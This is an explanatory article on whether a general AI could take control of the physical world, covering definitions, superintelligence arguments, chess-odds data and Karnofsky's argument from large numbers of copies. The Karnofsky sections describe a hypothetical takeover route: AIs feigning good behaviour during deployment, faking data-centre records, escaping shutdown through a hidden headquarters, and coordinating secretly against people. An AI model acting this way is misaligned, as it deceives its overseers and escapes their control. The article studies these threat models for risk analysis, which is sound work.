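# Whether a general AI could control the physical world: physical limits and dependence on human infrastructure

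## What broad control over the world would mean

Whether a general AI could control the physical world is disputed in the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect AI systems that think better than people do, and conclude that such systems could take control of human affairs or end them. Others accept much of that forecast but reject the conclusion, because a system that runs on servers needs electricity, spare parts, laboratories and physical labor, all of which people currently supply. The dispute draws on physics, the theory of computation, economics and, increasingly, what AI systems have already done.

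The dispute is about whether AI could take broad control of the world. Whether it would want to is a separate question, which matters much less if AI would lose a conflict with humanity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists finding out whether AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control as one research task, and learning how often and why they use them as another. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run effects of AI, assumes the motive in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that join forces to overthrow humanity, and then asks how the fight would go.

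### The basic terms

General AI means an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people or better. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, compared two definitions of the term in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wikipedia's is AI that matches or surpasses people "across virtually all cognitive tasks". Read literally, OpenAI's definition includes a good deal of physical labour, such as plumbing and nursing, while Wikipedia's leaves it out. The cognitive definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether a system that can design a bridge could get one built.

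A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks but would still be subject to physical law. People disagree about whether one can exist, but most arguments about control concern what would follow if it can.

Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it. Power is the ability to change the world as one wishes, which also takes access, resources and other people's cooperation. A surgeon in a prison cell still has the capability to remove an appendix but lacks the power to do so. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent reach many kinds of goal, such as money. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that capability turns into power so readily, prefer "the ability to modify one's environment". The AI Futures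 Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes that phrase but disputes how they use it. Bales's usage refers to the means and Narayanan and Kapoor's to the effect, but under either, an engineer could not determine a model's power by examining the model alone.

Takeover happens when AI systems gain control over the world that humans can no longer reverse. This irreversibility distinguishes it from an accident or a temporary setback. *The Singapore Consensus* uses a similar test for loss of control, "no clear path to regaining control", and includes both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes active from passive loss, and Bales reserves the word takeover for active seizure. Active seizure is much harder for the AI because it has to overcome people who resist, whereas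 in passive loss people hand over control themselves, usually because they benefit from doing so.

Control over what, though? Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build decent lives, to get food and shelter and keep up friendships.
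- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Disenfranchisement is closest to what most writers mean by takeover. Karnofsky's "defeat" is a stricter standard, requiring that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. A world in which people live comfortably but decide nothing would be disenfranchisement in Bales's sense but not defeat in Karnofsky's. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting AI that strong is speculative.

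Much smaller losses of control are already common. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control as existing at several levels, so people can lose it at a lower level and still have it at a higher one. If a bank's trading software makes unintended trades for an hour, the bank has lost control of its trades, but the exchange can still halt the market. This account correctly implies that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time. The phrase "loss of control" therefore needs care, because it can refer to an hour of unintended trades or to the end of human government.

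### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about AI and the physical world often slide between four claims:

1. The omnipotence claim: enough intelligence lets an AI achieve any outcome that physics permits, quickly and from a weak starting position.
2. The takeover claim: AI systems could overpower humanity and keep it from regaining control.
3. The self-sufficiency claim: AI systems could maintain and copy themselves if every human vanished.
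4. The damage claim: an AI could do very large damage, on the scale of a war or a pandemic.

These claims run from strongest to weakest, and each can be true when the one before it is false. Suppose an AI that runs in data centres on one island has so much leverage over the major governments, through their secrets and the software in their weapons, that they obey it and see no way out. The AI has taken over, but it is not omnipotent. It cannot have a new chip factory by next week, because even obedient builders have to wait for concrete to set.

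In a different case, the AI has no hold on any government, but the island has mines, a power station, a chip plant and robots that maintain them all. The AI would carry on if humanity vanished, but as long as humans are around, a single navy could destroy the island in an afternoon. The self-sufficiency claim is therefore true in this case, but the takeover claim is not.

Finally, the damage claim can be true of an AI even when the self-sufficiency claim is false. An AI with no robots, whose power station is run by human technicians, could talk a handful of people through making and releasing a pathogen that kills millions. The technicians would then stop coming to work, and before long the AI's servers would stop too.

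AI systems could also take over without being self-sufficient, as the obedient builders in the first version suggest. Cotra thinks it plausible that they could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. But they would have to become self-sufficient before they could kill everyone and survive.

The takeover claim also differs in kind from the omnipotence claim, because it is a comparison between AI and its human opponents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the comparison as a gap,

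$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where the first term stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t*, and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. Neither term has a unit, so nobody can calculate *G*, and the paper concedes that a widening gap would not by itself establish catastrophe. The subtraction is still useful as a reminder. A proof that nothing can forecast the weather a year ahead would sink the omnipotence claim and leave the takeover claim where it was, because generals cannot forecast the weather either.

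Few people on either side claim that a general AI would be omnipotent. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the critics Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi come close to accusing their opponents of this when they complain that writers on general AI treat it as a "Philosopher's Stone" (the investor Marc Andreessen's phrase) that will dissolve human institutions. Some statements do invite the charge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, includes the idea that an AI with a perfect understanding of people could gain vast power merely by sending emails. But the people who worry most tend to acknowledge limits when they write carefully. Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI population to grow only until it nears hard physical limits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, grants that AI faces more barriers with factories and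 robots than in offices, but argues that they can be overcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known statement of the pessimistic case, do appeal to what physics permits. In Lawfare's summary, though, that appeal is about whether superintelligence can be built at all, since aeroplanes and nuclear weapons also once seemed out of reach and physics allowed them. Their online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists, among the objections the book addresses, that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics.

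Showing that an AI could not be omnipotent may therefore refute a position that nobody holds. People disagree about the other three claims, and about how much power an AI would need for them to be true.

### How a program reaches the world

A language model produces text, and other AI models produce images or strings of numbers. Nothing outside the computer changes until something else acts on that output. An actuator is anything through which an AI moves matter, such as a robot, a factory machine, or a person who follows its instructions. A program can reach an actuator through four channels, and most plans would use several in a row.

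- Software. An AI with access to a network can send messages, run code, change records and, if it finds a security flaw, enter systems whose owners never invited it. The effect stays inside computers unless one of them controls equipment.
- Machines. Some computers do control equipment. Bales notes that AI systems already drive cars and operate military drones, if only as prototypes in some cases. The limit here is stock: an AI can command only the machines that exist, that have a connection, and that somebody keeps in repair.
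- Money. An AI that can earn or steal money can rent servers and pay for goods, laboratory work and labour. Karnofsky suggests research and financial trading as sources of income. Payment needs a seller, though, and large purchases need an account, a legal owner and an address for delivery.
- People. An AI can hire, persuade, deceive or threaten. Karnofsky's list includes honest promises, along the lines of better treatment for those who help early. A human ally can also sign leases and own property, which would make an AI's base of operations look like anybody else's business.

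People are by far the most versatile actuators available to an AI. There are billions of them, they can open a jammed valve or find a missing part without special programming, and they have legal standing. They can also refuse, misunderstand, talk to the police or be unavailable. An AI that wanted a laboratory to synthesise a compound today would need funds, a plausible customer identity, a willing supplier and a technician, and each of these adds delay and a chance that somebody notices.

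This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers where an AI is deployed as well as the capabilities that loss of control would require, such as deception and the ability to make and maintain copies of itself. A model can do more in a company that has given it email, a budget and access to a warehouse than on an isolated test machine.

### What AI systems can do in November 2026

The strongest AI systems do some computer work very well but still fail at most long professional tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's own figure of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating ordinary computer programs. Scores are much lower on GDPx, a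 set of 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, that the research firm SemiAnalysis released this month. With eight hours allowed for each task, the first leader, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12%, and every model scored zero in law, as Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports; safety filters account for some of the failures in biology and cybersecurity. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November. Achievements in the physical world are narrower. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This was one kind of task, in a building that people designed and maintain, and the system failed about once in every 25 attempts.

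### Where the three positions part

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would find ways around most practical limits, including the shortages of workers, data and time that stop human planners. Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than skilled people would be enough to gain broad control if they were numerous and worked together. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability alone does not give an AI system power. They write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, so improving its design cannot remove them.

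These views are less like points on one scale than they appear. Karnofsky's argument does not depend on superintelligence, so showing that superintelligence is impossible would not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that AI progress will stall, so a startling new model would not refute their view. They say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the AI Futures Project's, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology changes a society.

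The disagreement breaks down into narrower questions, and evidence bears on some of them. One is what physics and computation rule out. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that markets and societies react to whoever tries to steer them, and that no intelligence could efficiently predict some complex systems. A related question is how far reasoning can replace experiments, which can only run so fast. Another is which jobs in power stations, mines and chip factories AI systems would have to take over before they could do without people, and how fast robots could take them over. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra believes that self-sufficient AI is close, while Lee believes it may never come. People also disagree about how much to infer from what AI systems have so far done through networks and people, and about how much control a catastrophe would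 require. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that quite limited systems can create hard control problems if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

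## The view that superior intelligence would overcome most practical limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), they think most forecasts about AI are hard but see "one easy call": people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. The chapter on how a conflict would go is titled "We'd Lose".

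Proponents of this view argue that human brains are far below the level of intelligence physics allows, so machines could become much smarter than people. They add that modest advantages in technology and planning have often been enough to win conflicts. Their case does not rest on any particular weapon or plan. They argue that the weaker side cannot list everything the stronger side might do, so people's failure to think of a winning plan for the AI is poor evidence that none exists.

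### How far brains are from the limits

Evolution keeps small changes that each help on their own, so it rarely corrects a bad design. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a giraffe nerve that runs from the brain down the whole length of the neck, around the aorta and back up to the larynx, so signals take ten to twenty times longer than necessary. Evolution also produced the human brain, and they see no reason to think that the brain is near a physical limit.

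They put a number on speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. Then, taking one billion switches a second,

$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{switches per second}}{10^{3}\ \text{switches per spike}\times 10^{2}\ \text{spikes per second}} = 10^{4},$$

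so a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes. It would also need no sleep, and it could copy itself and share what each copy had learned. All this comes before any improvement in the quality of its thinking.

The calculation is about what hardware permits, and is presented that way. It covers how long a chain of signals takes, but not how many chips a whole mind would need or what they would cost. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up anything outside the computer, although *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that a fast thinker can often find a quicker test.

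A bigger gap in the argument is the step from intelligence to power. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis answered that a much larger earlier increase brought no comparable gain in power. If he is right, extra intelligence increases power unevenly, and nobody can predict the next gain from the last one.

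In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that intelligence is not one quantity, that more of it may not always bring more power, and that capabilities can hit bottlenecks. They deny only that these bottlenecks happen to lie near the human level. That is reasonable, since nothing required evolution to stop exactly where thinking stops being useful. But it doesn't answer Davis's question of how much power each further increase in intelligence would bring.

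Proponents of this view cite history as evidence that a modest advantage in ability can bring a large gain in power. The Spanish conquistadors overthrew empires with technology and cunning that Kokotajlo (2020) calls "better but not that much better" than their opponents'. Smallpox and local allies also contributed a lot, so the conquests are weak evidence of what skill alone can achieve. They are better evidence that defenders can fail to anticipate what an opponent can do. According to *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, the Aztecs did not appreciate the power of Spanish cannon and boats until they had seen them in action.

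### Ladders and helicopters

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, turned this into a general argument in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (May 2025). He imagines a chimpanzee that has climbed a tree and feels safe from humans, but could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. He argues that a superintelligence might have strategies as far beyond human ideas as the helicopter is beyond the chimpanzee's.

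Alexander also gives the sceptics' reply, which is that humans, unlike chimps, can imagine things they cannot build. People write stories about starships, so if an AI built one they would be impressed but not baffled. Perhaps no invention is beyond human imagination in the way that a helicopter is beyond a chimp's, and all that remains are technologies people can imagine, which somebody may or may not manage to build. In that case people could list most of the ways an AI might attack and then check how hard each one is.

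Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can foresee some of the routes an AI might take. They write in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the next century's inventions, but could have foreseen those that people could already reason about using known science. Their book tells a story of how a disaster might happen, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes is only an example. They claim that any human list of routes will be incomplete, and that an AI needs to find only one that works.

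Computer security provides some support for this view, because engineers have often proved a system safe and then seen it fail. Suppose a password has eight lower-case letters. An attacker who learns only whether each guess is right or wrong faces 26⁸ possibilities, about 209 billion. But suppose the program checks the letters from left to right and stops at the first wrong one. A guess with a correct first letter then takes slightly longer to fail. By timing the responses precisely, an attacker can find the letters one at a time, with at most 26 guesses for each and 208 in total. The calculation of 209 billion possibilities was correct, but it assumed that the attacker would learn only whether each guess was right or wrong, and the response times revealed more.

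A proof that an AI could not escape has the same weakness, since it covers only the routes that its author modelled. The analogy has limits, though. An attacker can exploit the flaw in this example only by submitting guesses and timing the replies, and engineers can remove it by making the program check all eight letters every time. Attackers also usually get many attempts, because a failed guess does them little harm, whereas an AI that tried to seize a power grid and failed might not get another chance.

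### A test with photographs

Alexander wanted evidence on whether anything was left in the helicopter category. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, had reported that o3, then OpenAI's latest model, could identify a Californian beach from a picture of sand, surf and a kite. He borrowed her long set of instructions and tried the model on pictures of his own. The first came from Google Street View. The rest were old personal photographs that had never been online. He re-saved screenshots of them to remove any hidden location data, and flipped them left to right. The results were mixed:

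- Shown a featureless plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico, o3 named the right region. When he asked for an exact spot, it was about 110 miles off.
- It placed some rocks on a mountain trail in Nepal, with the flag of an imaginary country stuck among them, just north-east of Gorak Shep, which Alexander counted as exactly right.
- It guessed that a dormitory room in California was in Ohio, though it got the period right.
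- It placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest.
- It took a brown rectangle of river water for the Ganges. The correct answer, the Mekong, was its fourth guess.
- It put his old house in Michigan, seen from outside, in Minnesota.

The Nepal answer impressed him most, and his readers attacked it. One pointed out, in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, that Everest is the obvious guess for a flag planted among high rocks. Alexander thought this explanation unlikely, because the model's reasoning described the trail and not just the mountain. He then tested the model on two more mountains. It got Mount Fuji right, but its first five guesses for part of a photograph of Mount Olympus were all wrong. When he gave it the full photograph, Olympus was its third guess.

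Other readers tested o3 themselves. In one test of ten photographs, four guesses were correct or within about three kilometres, and three were off by more than 3,000 kilometres. The model did best at tourist spots, which people photograph often. Another reader suggested that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on similar tasks, in which case the result would be weak evidence of general intelligence. One benchmark put the best AI systems about level with professional human players.

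Alexander's test used only six pictures, which he picked himself, so it cannot measure much. Locating a photograph is also very different from changing anything in it. The test does show that most people underestimate how much information an ordinary picture contains, but they also underestimate what human experts can do. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* describes Trevor Rainbolt, a champion at the game, correctly guessing that a photograph of plain blue sky came from Indonesia. Alexander ended up slightly calmer. The model seemed to rely on vegetation, sky colour and rock type, which people understand, and it failed when a picture held too little information.

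### What would count against the argument

Someone can defend any claim about what a superintelligence could do by saying that humans can't foresee how it would do it. Suppose someone claims that a superintelligence could drain the Pacific Ocean within a week. An engineer explains why no pump could do it, and the person replies that a superintelligence would think of something better than pumps. No evidence could count against that reply, so it gives no reason to believe the claim.

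A sensible version of this view is that people could expect a superintelligence to win a conflict with a government without knowing how, just as a club player can be sure of losing to Magnus Carlsen without knowing what moves he will make. But the club player's confidence comes from Carlsen's record against other people under the same rules. No superintelligence has a record against a government, so confidence that one would win has to come from other contests, and how much confidence they justify depends on how similar they are to that conflict.

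People could test this argument if they stated it as a claim about limits. If more intelligence finds ways around practical limits, better systems should succeed where weaker ones failed under the same handicap. A limit that stayed the same as systems improved would count against the claim, at least for that limit. A few such limits are already known, such as the fact that no amount of intelligence can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses.

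Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes something similar for technology. People would pick a specific invention, such as a self-replicating space probe, and state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. This would replace the vague claim that an AI "would find a way" with an estimate that could be proved wrong.

### Chess with missing pieces

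Chess allows a more direct test, because players can remove pieces from the stronger side and count the results. Players call this giving odds. Ratings measure skill, and a player who is *d* points stronger should score on average

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw worth half a point. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%. Grandmasters usually have ratings above 2,500.

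An earlier sceptical estimate was that a top chess engine could not make up for the loss of its queen, even though it plays far better than any human. Such an engine is rated about 3,500, and each pawn's worth of material adds about 200 rating points. Without its queen, the engine should therefore play at roughly 1,500, and any grandmaster should beat it easily.

That estimate was badly wrong for fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes how the developers of this neural-network chess engine trained special versions to play at odds. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run these versions, reported a series against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Leela Chess Zero later published *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which covers slow games with prize money, and *Leela Odds Challenges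 on Lichess* (2026), which covers a public contest at fast speeds.

| Leela gives up | Human's time | Opponent | Result for Leela | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | A few minutes | Nakamura | Won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
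| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players to international masters, average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen | About a minute | Nakamura | Drawn match | Kaufman |

Superior skill in chess can evidently make up for a large material disadvantage. In the contest where Leela gave up its queen for a knight, Xiong was the only entrant who finished ahead, although several other grandmasters tried. In the slow games in Jerusalem, another engine scored the accuracy of the players' moves. Nobody beat Leela with less than 97% accuracy, and some people lost with 90 to 92%, so a few small mistakes could lose the game despite an extra rook.

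Time matters almost as much as material, however. Leela's results at rook odds corresponded to a rating of 2,909 when its opponents had about three minutes, but only 2,321 when they had ninety. By the formula above, a player rated 600 points lower than an opponent scores about 3%. Leela's rating fell because people played much better when they had time to check for traps. Humans would therefore have better chances against an AI that attacked slowly and visibly than against one that forced them to respond within minutes.

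A large enough handicap can outweigh superior skill. One reader who commented on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games at many different handicaps, had played about fifteen ordinary games of chess in their life. They beat Leela on roughly the tenth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. They traded pieces until Leela had so few moves left that they could check each one. People who doubt Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an AI without hands, arguing that skill needs something to work with.

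The Jerusalem result rests on only 31 games, and many of the players were young and probably stronger than their ratings. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the online statistics may overstate the engine's strength, because the author wins more often than they imply he should.

Leela was also prepared in a way that an AI attempting a takeover might not be. Its developers trained it against a model of how people play, so it learned which positions lead people into mistakes. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in odds games, finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means accepting a worse position. By December 2025 the odds versions had played over a million games online against people and other opponents. An AI could not rehearse overthrowing a government a million times, but one that talks to millions of people every day would get plenty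 of practice at persuasion.

In Jerusalem, the chess engine Leela won games with tactics that strong players can usually spot if they have enough time. It created so many complications that its opponents eventually missed a tactic. This fits the sceptics' picture of an AI that does familiar things extremely well, but chess could hardly have shown anything else, since its rules fix every possible move.

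### Whether the real world gives skill more room

Yudkowsky and Soares could naturally reply with that last point. Chess players see the whole board and can't invent new pieces or win over their opponent's, whereas people in the real world can hide information, build new weapons and change sides. If superior skill is worth nothing at noughts and crosses and at least a rook at chess, it might be worth far more in a contest with many more options.

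The chess results give this reply some support. The beginner won by reducing Leela's options, which suggests that skill matters more when a player has more options. Leela Chess Zero also estimates that human players need to be about 100 rating points stronger to hold their own in Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the starting position. Players can't rely on memorised openings there, and unfamiliar positions seem to favour whoever calculates better.

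But a world with more options than chess also has more hidden obstacles. The chess engine Leela can calculate exactly what follows from a move because it knows all the rules. An AI planning to take over a port would not know which cranes were broken, which manager ignored emails, or which guard had changed shifts that morning. Even a plan that nobody anticipated could fail for reasons the AI hadn't foreseen. People could also respond in ways that have no equivalent in chess, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

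The biggest uncertainty is the size of the handicap. Kaufman knows that Leela starts without a rook, but nobody knows whether an AI with no factories and no legal standing is missing the equivalent of a knight or nearly everything except its king. The AI's handicap might also shrink over time, because an AI that earns money can acquire what it lacks, whereas Leela can regain its rook only by promoting a pawn. Lawfare concludes that the book leaves open whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The chess results don't settle that either, but they rule out the simple argument that a large material advantage makes the weaker thinker safe.

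## The view that large numbers of human-level AIs would be enough

In Holden Karnofsky's argument, the AIs are no more skilled than humans and win because there are so many of them. His 2022 post on Cold Takes describes a scenario in which, around 2036, a company builds a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer, then runs a great many copies of it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), he said the whole case for extreme concern about AI holds even if no AI ever becomes smarter than a human. He does not rule out superintelligence, but he thinks people can argue about it forever, whereas nobody doubts that software can be copied.

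### Counting the copies

Developers need far more computing power to train an AI system than to run it. Once training ends, the same computing power can run many copies. Karnofsky takes both of his figures from an earlier report by Cotra, which estimated how much computing a human-level system would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations (single additions or multiplications) and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

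$$N = \frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15\times10^{7}} \approx 3.2\times 10^{8}.$$

That is about 317 million copies, each running for a year. It is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Copies can work around the clock, so if each thought at human speed, they would do the work of about 1.4 billion people with full-time jobs. Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, since the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it.

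Both inputs change the answer in proportion, so the one that could be further off matters more. Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run each AI was ten times the figure Karnofsky used. The training figure has a much wider range. The largest training run that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, knows of is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's figure.

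| Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ (Cotra's central estimate) | 32 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 16,000 |

Karnofsky points out that there would be more copies if human-level AI arrived later. By the same reasoning, there would be far fewer at first if it came soon, from a training run not much bigger than today's. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would grow from Grok 4's size to 10³⁰ operations in a little under five years.

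### What newer figures change

The training run is no longer a good guide to how much hardware a leading company has. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, an Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard unit, at the end of 2025. About half of its computing that year went on serving customers. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, though chips that run language models usually manage between 5% and 30% of that. In eleven days at 30%, OpenAI's hardware could do as many operations as Grok 4's entire training run. If OpenAI used all of it to run human-level copies, then by Karnofsky's figure for the computing each copy needs, it could run about five million at once at 30%, or just under a million at 5%.

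Epoch AI reached a similar number by a different method in October 2025. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinks through the equivalent of roughly 240,000 tokens in a working day, so the models' output would equal that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person one hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. That median implies about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per worker per working day, compared with 2.9 × 10¹⁸ from Karnofsky's estimate of the computation needed to run a human-level AI. His figure has held up well, but the interval is so wide that much higher or lower figures would also have been consistent with it.

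Those workers exist only for tasks that AI can already do, and nobody has yet built the human-level worker that the calculation assumes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 its staff tried six leading models on real tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard they expect of an employee.

A few million copies would also be only about a thousandth of the human workforce. On current hardware, Karnofsky's argument therefore depends less on the first batch of copies than on how fast their numbers grow afterwards. More chips would help, but growth in computing power may slow. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic could use most of the world's supply within about five years if they kept outgrowing everyone else. After that, their computing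 power could keep quadrupling only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, and that spending is already near $1 trillion.

Falling AI costs could matter more. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If that rate applied to human-level systems, in under three years the same budget would run a thousand times as many copies. But the measurements come from tests of maths, science and games, and nobody knows whether costs would fall as quickly for a system that could do a whole job.

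### The hostile planet

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation on Earth and can act only over the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about them, and should worry about AIs in similar numbers for the same reason. He uses the same example to answer the objection that AIs have no bodies. The people on the other planet would have no bodies on Earth either, but they could recruit allies here, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and pay for it all by trading and selling research.

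The comparison with a hostile population on another planet leaves out the AIs' dependence on human infrastructure. That population would have its own farms and power stations, which nobody on Earth could reach. The AIs would run in buildings on Earth owned by the people they were fighting, who would also control their power supply.

Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down or attack the few areas that hold most of the servers. In his scenario, the AIs behave well while companies spread them through the economy, and meanwhile try to get a "headquarters" where nobody can switch them off. Human allies might rent a site for them, or the AIs might take over part of a company's data centre and fake the records so that they appear to be working on its business. From this headquarters they would earn money, develop weapons and arrange for factories to build robots with hidden back doors. Eventually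 it would be dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. AIs elsewhere would join in only once they had a good chance of winning.

Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily prevent this. Karnofsky uses the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If the world is full of powerful chips doing other work, a single escaped AI could hack or rent enough of them to copy itself, and the result might look like an ordinary finance firm from the outside.

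### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky assumes, without trying to show, that the AIs would cooperate against people. Critics have criticized this assumption more than any other part of the argument. Companies would build AIs for different purposes and would often want them to differ. The AIs' goals might conflict with one another's as much as with ours, and they would compete for the same servers, money and human helpers. A war between AIs could still be terrible for people, but it would not help AIs as a group take control.

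AIs don't need identical goals to form a coalition, however. Each member only has to expect to do better by joining, as in human alliances. Copies of one model might also find it easier to predict one another than human conspirators do. Suppose that 300 million copies know of a plot, and each has an independent chance of one in ten million of giving it away. The chance that none of them does is

$$\left(1-10^{-7}\right)^{3\times10^{8}} \approx e^{-30},$$

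or about one in ten trillion. A human plot of that size would leak. But copies of the same model are not independent. If one would keep quiet in a given situation, the others probably would too. The same similarity could also work against them, because a test that caught one copy might catch them all.

Besides keeping a campaign against the world's governments secret, the AIs would need to share a constantly updated picture of what was happening and divide up the work. Experience with large organisations suggests that this would be hard for a million AIs. But companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem, because a million AI workers who can't divide up a job aren't worth much. They would probably train their AIs to work in teams, and there are already recorded cases of many agents acting together.

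If AIs' ability to cooperate improved gradually, people might see small, clumsy conspiracies by AIs first and respond to them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares an AI takeover to civil wars, in which people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, since both sides in a civil war have many human supporters, while almost everybody would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a reason to resist it. But almost everybody loses from pandemics too, and governments have not worked together well to prepare for them.

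### Whether other AIs would balance them

Many companies and governments will have advanced AI, which might prevent any single system from overpowering the rest, but Karnofsky argues that this would not protect people if the AIs sided with one another against them. In that case, it would not matter who nominally owned the AIs, only how their total number and resources compared with those of humans. He does think the objection is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about new weapons.

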